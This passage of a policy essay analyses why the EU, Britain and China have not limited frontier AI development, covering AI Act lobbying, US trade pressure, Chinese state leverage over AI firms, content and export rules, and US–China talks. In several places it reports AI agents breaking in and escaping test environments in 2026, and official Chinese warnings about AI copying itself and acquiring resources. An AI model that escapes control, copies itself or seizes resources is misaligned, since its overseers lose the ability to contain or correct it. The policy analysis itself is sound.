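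The three governments did not get their main demand, because the final Act kept binding rules. But the stricter duties applied only to models above a threshold, which no Mistral model was then known to have reached. The exemptions for open-source models also benefited Mistral, which gave some of its models away. The lobbying seems to have partly succeeded, although legislators had other reasons to spare small developers and open research.

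Rivalry also played a part, even though neither country was close to leading. President Emmanuel Macron complained after the deal that Europe would be regulating things it no longer produced. A government that is behind may avoid restraint because it hopes to catch up, or because it fears depending on foreign technology. A retreat from regulation in Europe is therefore evidence against fear of losing a lead as the explanation, but not against every kind of rivalry. Germany's hope of catching up did not last long, as Aleph Alpha stopped trying to compete with the largest general-purpose models within about a year.

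### The rules that Europe postponed

In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Mistral, asked the European Commission to pause the AI Act for two years. The pause would have covered general-purpose models and "high-risk" uses of AI, such as choosing job applicants or deciding who gets a loan. The Commission refused, and the duties on general-purpose models took effect on schedule the next month.

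Four months later, the Commission proposed to postpone the high-risk rules after all. Most would apply from December 2027 instead of August 2026, and those for AI in products such as medical devices would apply from August 2028. Legislators had reached a provisional agreement on the package of changes by May 2026, according to Osborne Clarke's *Artificial intelligence* (2026).

Postponing the high-risk rules helped the many European banks, manufacturers and other companies that use AI, but it left the duties on frontier developers, most of them American, in place. If the Commission had mainly wanted to please Mistral or the US government, it would probably have delayed those duties first. The Commission also had a practical reason for the postponement, because the technical standards that companies needed were not ready.

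### Threats from Washington

In August 2025, Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital taxes or rules he thought discriminated against American technology companies. That December, the US trade representative's office named nine European companies, including the French AI laboratory Mistral, that could face fees or restrictions in the United States if the European Union did not change its policies. The threat gave France a new reason to soften European rules, since enforcing them against American laboratories could lead to US penalties on Mistral.

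Such threats mostly concerned taxes, competition law and online content, not the AI Act, but they could have made officials more cautious about every technology rule. The duties on general-purpose models still took effect, and the Commission gained its enforcement powers on the planned date.

Trade pressure doesn't explain Britain's missing bill very well either. In his October speech, Narayan boasted of banning the use of AI to create intimate images without consent, standing up to "the richest man in the world" and announcing a social media ban for under-16s. These measures impose rules on American companies, which a government that simply obeyed Washington would have avoided. But voters can easily see the harm they address, and none of them puts access to frontier models at risk, the danger Reynolds gave as his reason.

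### A condition of sale or a limit on development?

The AI Act mainly sets conditions for selling a model in Europe, so a company that dislikes them can still train the model and sell it elsewhere. Some companies may adopt European safety practices worldwide because maintaining two sets of practices is expensive. However, no developer is publicly known to have slowed a training run because of the Act.

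The first enforcement cases could change that. After the break-ins by AI agents in summer 2026, the Commission asked Anthropic and OpenAI about their security, outside evaluation and monitoring. It plans to open formal investigations of both companies in December or January, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. A Commission spokesperson said only that officials were assessing the companies' answers.

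The companies have a plausible defence, because the Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that a Commission official said the rules would not apply during testing, but would apply if a model escaped and affected the European market. Constantin (2026) notes in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers dispute how far the Act reaches. Providers of systemic-risk models must assess risks from development as well as from sale, which supports the Commission, but a company can answer that this duty doesn't yet apply to an unreleased model.

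If the Commission won, a European rule would govern how a company in San Francisco tests unreleased models. The rule would place a condition on development but still not limit its pace. If the Commission lost, the Act would have little force against the kind of accident that prompted the investigations.

### The Paris Call and the Manchester compact

European leaders have also sought international agreements. On November 9, 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share warnings about serious incidents. According to The Next Web, the text sets no deadlines or common risk limits, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

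Burnham wants the G20 to sign a "Manchester compact" in November 2027. His proposals include human control, incident reporting and independent assessment of how companies manage risks, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. None would cap the pace of development. Britain could make reporting and assessment compulsory without waiting for the G20, but Reynolds's answer suggests that ministers don't want to go first.

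### Why Brussels legislated and London did not

The European Union may have found the AI Act easier to pass because it depends little on frontier AI companies. It has few AI laboratories whose departure would reduce employment or tax revenue, and two of the governments that opposed the rules for general-purpose models had domestic companies to protect. But Britain also depends little on British-owned frontier companies, and it has no such law.

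The larger European market explains part of the difference, since companies would lose more by leaving it. Timing probably explains more. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT and the investment boom, and the European Parliament only had to add rules for general-purpose models to a bill already under consideration. Britain would have had to introduce a new law during the boom, while it was courting American investors. Keeping the status quo now favours the industry in Britain, which has no law to repeal, but not in the EU, where companies would need a majority of governments and the European Parliament to remove the duties.

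## China's control over its AI companies

A Chinese AI company can't fund an opposition party and has little hope of beating the central government in court. But that government also needs economic growth and has the United States as a rival. If lobbying were the main reason governments don't limit frontier AI, China should be more willing than the United States to slow it.

### Small stakes and wide powers

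The Chinese state owns little of the companies it relies on for AI. *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China's AI Development Path* (Cheng and Lim, European Corporate Governance Institute, 2025) examined 15 companies that the science ministry named "AI National Champions" between 2017 and 2019. The state's average stake was 6.17%, and the state held no shares in ten of the companies, including Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and Tencent. Because the list ends in 2019, it leaves out DeepSeek and Moonshot, two of the most important Chinese laboratories today.

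Chinese state investors sometimes hold a "golden share" in a company, often about 1%, which gives them a veto over decisions such as major investments and top appointments. A fund controlled by the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator that writes many of the rules for Alibaba and Tencent, has bought small stakes in subsidiaries of both companies.

Company founders also hold political posts, which they use to lobby for policies. Pony Ma of Tencent submitted more than 50 proposals as a member of the national legislature. Robin Li of Baidu, a member of the main advisory body, pressed for rules that would help driverless cars, in which Baidu has invested heavily. This is instrumental power, but it depends on the Communist Party's goodwill. Li was asking for help with a technology that the party already favours, and he has no way to spend millions opposing a candidate, as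 Leading the Future did when Alex Bores ran for Congress.

The state is also a major customer that sets strict terms. In one contract that Cheng and Lim examined, the facial recognition company Yitu had to hand over its source code to a police bureau and delete all the data it had received. In another, Huawei would owe 30% of the contract's value if it kept copies of government data. Cheng and Lim use these contracts to dispute the common claim that Chinese companies advance by training on the state's surveillance data, though they accept that undisclosed arrangements may exist.

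Suppliers that depend on such contracts have poor alternatives if they lose them. Revenue at SenseTime, another facial recognition company, fell 10.6% in 2023 as its income from city projects shrank and public bodies left bills unpaid.

### Why cities court AI companies

Local governments are much more eager than Beijing to please AI companies. Beijing sets national goals for AI, but cities and provinces decide how to meet them, and local officials' promotions depend partly on measurable results such as growth and new technology. Shenzhen offers up to 500 million yuan (about $69 million) a year for developing and training models. Guizhou, a poorer inland province, attracts data centres with cheap land and hydroelectric power.

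Some Chinese cities compete for AI companies by regulating them lightly. In 2022, Wuhan let Baidu run driverless taxis on public roads, although no national law settled who would be liable for an accident. Baidu had more than 400 of these taxis in the city by 2024, when one hit a pedestrian.

Lindblom's mechanism evidently doesn't depend on elections. A Chinese mayor who wants a promotion has much the same reason to court investors as an elected governor who wants another term, and a company can seek better terms by threatening to move to another city. That threat doesn't work against the central government, which loses nothing if a laboratory moves from Shenzhen to Hangzhou.

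Leaving China altogether is much harder. Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents, moved from China to Singapore, and Meta agreed to buy it in December 2025. Chinese authorities reviewed the deal on security grounds and had it reversed, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). China's central government can therefore block the kind of exit that gives companies structural power in other countries.

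### The crackdown on Ant, Alibaba and Didi

In October 2020, Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, publicly accused financial regulators of stifling innovation. Ant Group, the payments company Ma controlled, was about to raise around $34 billion in what would have been the world's largest share offering. The authorities stopped it two days before trading was due to begin.

The following April, the competition regulator fined Alibaba $2.8 billion for preventing merchants from selling on rival sites. Alibaba thanked the government for its oversight, whereas Anthropic sued the Pentagon. In July 2021, days after the ride-hailing company Didi sold shares in New York, the internet regulator ordered app stores to remove its app.

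| Company | Approximate value before | Approximate value after |
|---|---|---|
| Ant | $315 billion (planned offering, 2020) | $79 billion (share buyback, July 2023) |
| Alibaba | $860 billion (October 2020) | $320 billion (end of 2021) |
| Didi | $68 billion (share offering, June 2021) | $11 billion (departure from the New York exchange, June 2022) |

These losses add up to more than $800 billion, though the sum counts part of Ant's loss twice because Alibaba owned a third of Ant. Alibaba's loss was almost 200 times its fine. Most of the damage came from investors who expected worse to follow, which fits Fred Block's account of business confidence. Slower Chinese growth and fears that American exchanges would expel Chinese companies also contributed. Many of the shareholders were foreign, so part of the loss fell outside China.

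The government accepted these losses for more than a year. Then, in March 2022, after another steep fall in share prices, Vice-Premier Liu He promised policies to support markets and said the campaign should finish soon. The economy grew by only about 3% that year, against a target of around 5.5%, and youth unemployment passed 21% in June 2023. Lockdowns and a housing slump probably did more harm than the crackdown, but they left the government less able to bear the crackdown's economic damage. In February 2025, President Xi Jinping met a group of entrepreneurs that included Ma.

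Concern about growth therefore seems to have limited how long the state was willing to frighten investors, although it didn't stop the campaign from starting. Rivalry with the United States may also have helped end it. A month before Xi's meeting, DeepSeek had released a model that alarmed American investors, and by then Beijing had good reason to want the support of its technology companies.

The episode is also weaker evidence about AI than the size of the losses suggests. The government was trying to steer money towards chips and AI at the time, and regulators were willing to hurt payments, online shopping and ride-hailing companies, whose products they considered less important to national power.

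### What a model must pass before release

Developers must file their algorithms and their models with the authorities before offering a chatbot to the Chinese public. This "dual filing" requires them to disclose how they manage risks, protect data, test for accuracy and moderate content, according to Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026).

China's content rules require that at least 96% of a model's training material count as safe and that the model refuse at least 95% of test questions designed to draw out forbidden answers, according to 24.KG's *Китай ужесточил регулирование искусственного интеллекта*, which cites The Wall Street Journal. Unsafe material includes violence, discrimination and anything that encourages people to subvert the state. Companies must also label everything their AI generates. Alibaba and DeepSeek helped draft these requirements.

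A model could meet both quotas and still be dangerously good at hacking, because the quotas concern what it will talk about. But the checks can keep a product off the market, as they did with Baidu's chatbot for about six months. That power puts the checks on the third rung of restraint, above the laws of California, New York and Illinois.

Rules from April 2026 apply more directly to AI development. Companies, universities and research institutes must set up ethics committees to review AI projects before they go ahead, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026). Some projects need a further review by experts, including the development of highly autonomous systems for uses where safety or health is at stake, according to Yicai Global's *China Unveils First Trial AI Ethics Guidelines*.

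No American state requires a review before research begins. But most projects will face review only by a committee the developer set up or a service it hired, and the rules do not limit how capable a model may be. The rules' effect will depend on standards that government institutes have yet to write.

| Measure | What it requires | Could it slow a frontier model? |
|---|---|---|
| Filing | Disclosure to regulators before public launch | Yes, by delaying release |
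| Content rules | Safe training material and refusals | Yes, by delaying release and limiting training data |
| Labelling | Marks on AI-generated content | No |
| Ethics review | A committee's approval before a project starts | Possibly, if committees are strict |

Regulators have also softened rules that companies would have struggled to follow. Draft rules on AI companions would have required a human to take over the conversation if a user seemed suicidal. The final version, also from April, requires only "necessary intervention measures" and a call to a guardian or emergency contact. But it is stricter than the draft about children, and bans virtual romantic partners for minors.

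### Official warnings about losing control

Chinese officials have warned about uncontrollable AI for longer than the Trump administration has. According to Prothom Alo's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, a safety framework that the internet regulator oversaw in September 2024 raised the possibility that AI might acquire resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. The 2025 edition added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence. It also acknowledged that criminals could adapt freely downloadable models, but it proposed little more than better assessment of security flaws, which Carnegie Endowment (2025) found unsatisfying.

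TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, published the latest edition, *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, in 2026. The framework describes AI that has begun to improve itself and raises the question of whether progress might outpace human control, which is close to the first reason Dario Amodei gave for a slowdown. But it also makes promoting AI innovation the top priority. The frameworks are non-binding guidance for companies and regulators.

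China is preparing some firmer rules for AI agents. In May 2026, three government bodies told developers of agents to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour, and named "operational loss of control" as a risk. Officials have also begun to draft a compulsory safety standard for agents. Brian Tse of the research group Concordia AI told Reuters that the standard would be the first of its kind in the world (*How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, The Standard, 2026).

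A general AI law looks further off. Three groups of legal scholars have published drafts, but state media ran two articles in April arguing against passing such a law yet. The Cybersecurity Law has included a clause on AI since January 2026, but DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China* (2026) describes it as mainly committing the government to better monitoring and ethical norms.

None of these measures caps computing power or the pace of progress. The shortage of advanced chips limits Chinese developers far more. By October 2026, the largest Chinese training runs had used about 2 × 10²⁵ calculations, according to Epoch AI figures cited by ChinaTalk. That is a fifth of the threshold in California's SB 53, so an identical Chinese law would not have applied to any known Chinese model.

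Chinese AI laboratories are unlikely to take safety measures that the law does not require. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), based on conversations around an AI conference in Shanghai, found that the laboratories generally treat safety as a matter of compliance rather than a research priority of their own.

### Keeping Chinese AI from leaving

On October 16, 2026, two ministries proposed export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI. A company would need a licence to send the core technology of a large model abroad if the model met any one of three tests:

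- Training took at least 10²⁶ calculations.
- The model has at least 2 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what it has learned.
- It ranks among the world's top ten on a measure such as performance, usage or safety.

The second test matters most for now because four Chinese models already meet it and none is known to meet the first. The third is so vague that almost any successful model might qualify. Rankings differ, and a company could reach the top ten on one narrow measure.

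According to Colville in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, the draft would ban outright the export of models that are highly capable of writing malicious code, escaping from closed test environments or copying themselves. It would also ban the export of agents built for military or other highly sensitive uses.

The controls would have wide exemptions. They would not apply to technology that is already public, and open-source exports could get licences automatically. Foreigners could keep using Chinese models through websites and apps. By contrast, the US Commerce Department in June treated a foreigner's use of Anthropic's Fable as an export.

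The commerce ministry said it wanted to prevent attacks on critical infrastructure and keep AI under human control, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). Those are probably not its only aims, because a ban on exporting dangerous models would still let Chinese companies build them and use them at home. The draft rules look more like an attempt to keep valuable technology out of foreign hands and prevent another deal like Manus. They might also speed up some releases, since a company can avoid them by publishing a large model before they take effect.

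The wide exemption for open-source models also shows how much Beijing values them. Free Chinese models have won users around the world, and Xi reaffirmed his support for them in July. A strict limit on publishing them would reduce a danger, because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it, but China would also lose one of its main advantages over American companies.

### Three meetings between Trump and Xi

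Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. In May they agreed to start government talks on AI, the first under Trump according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). The later meetings produced both written commitments and spoken claims.

| Meeting | Published in writing | Said by officials |
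|---|---|---|
| Washington, September | Both governments: a channel for discussing AI incidents | Trump: the United States will not slow its AI work |
| Shenzhen, November | China: more cooperation on AI, which should stay under human control | US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent: humans must take part in any military decision that AI makes |

The incident channel is the firmest result because both governments announced it, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported. Bessent's claim is much weaker evidence. He made it in a television interview, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), and neither government put it in a written statement after the talks. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* noted that the White House had not published any account of the meeting by the following day.

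A channel of this kind could stop one government from mistaking an escaped AI agent for a deliberate attack. But it doesn't make slowing down alone any safer for either side, so the incentive to race remains. Neither government is known to have offered the other a limit on development that inspectors could check. The talks therefore show that rivals can agree on something, but not whether either would accept limits if the other did too.

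Trump sounded unwilling to try a shared limit on AI development. "They want to stop our progress because we're leading China by a lot," he told reporters in September. The strength of that objection depends on the kind of limit. A shared cap of 10²⁶ calculations for training a model would bind American companies first, since Colville estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took about that many. Chinese developers could still increase their training computation fivefold. An equal cut in each country's rate of progress would be fairer to the leading country but much harder to measure.

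Beijing also reacted coldly when Amodei called for a slowdown that month. The state newspaper China Daily called it a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance and compared it to a club that writes its rules before announcing the guest list, according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. The complaint had some basis, because Amodei wanted democracies to agree among themselves first and to tighten controls on chips for China. Beijing would have had reason to reject that plan even if it shared all his fears.

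### Weaker lobbies, but no limit on development

China has no super PACs, and its government has shown it will destroy hundreds of billions of dollars of shareholder value to discipline a company. It still hasn't limited how powerful a model its companies may build. A government can therefore leave frontier development alone without being influenced by campaign money or the threat of a lawsuit. Quieter influence is harder to rule out, since Chinese companies advise on standards, sit in political bodies and help write the rules.

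Growth and rivalry don't prevent every restriction that hurts AI companies either. Under its content rules, China delays chatbots that might embarrass the party, even though its companies lose sales and time with each delay. Officials seem to restrain AI when they fear a particular harm enough. They have generally treated loss of control as a risk that standards and supervision can manage, so they may give the harm avoided a lower value in the decision rule.

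Separating growth from rivalry is much harder. When Guizhou provides cheap power for a data centre, it raises both the province's output and China's AI capability, and a limit on training would reduce both. Trivium China's *Regulating open source* (2026) argues that Beijing cares more about developing AI over the long term than about rushing to build the most advanced model. Beijing's refusal of many Nvidia chips fits that view, because a government desperate to reach the frontier would have bought them. But China also lacks the chips to rush, which makes it easier to be patient.

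That shortage makes China an imperfect test of a government's willingness to restrain AI. A government has little reason to cap training runs that its companies can't yet carry out, and American export controls already slow development somewhat. Beijing would face a harder choice if its companies obtained enough computing power to overtake the American laboratories.
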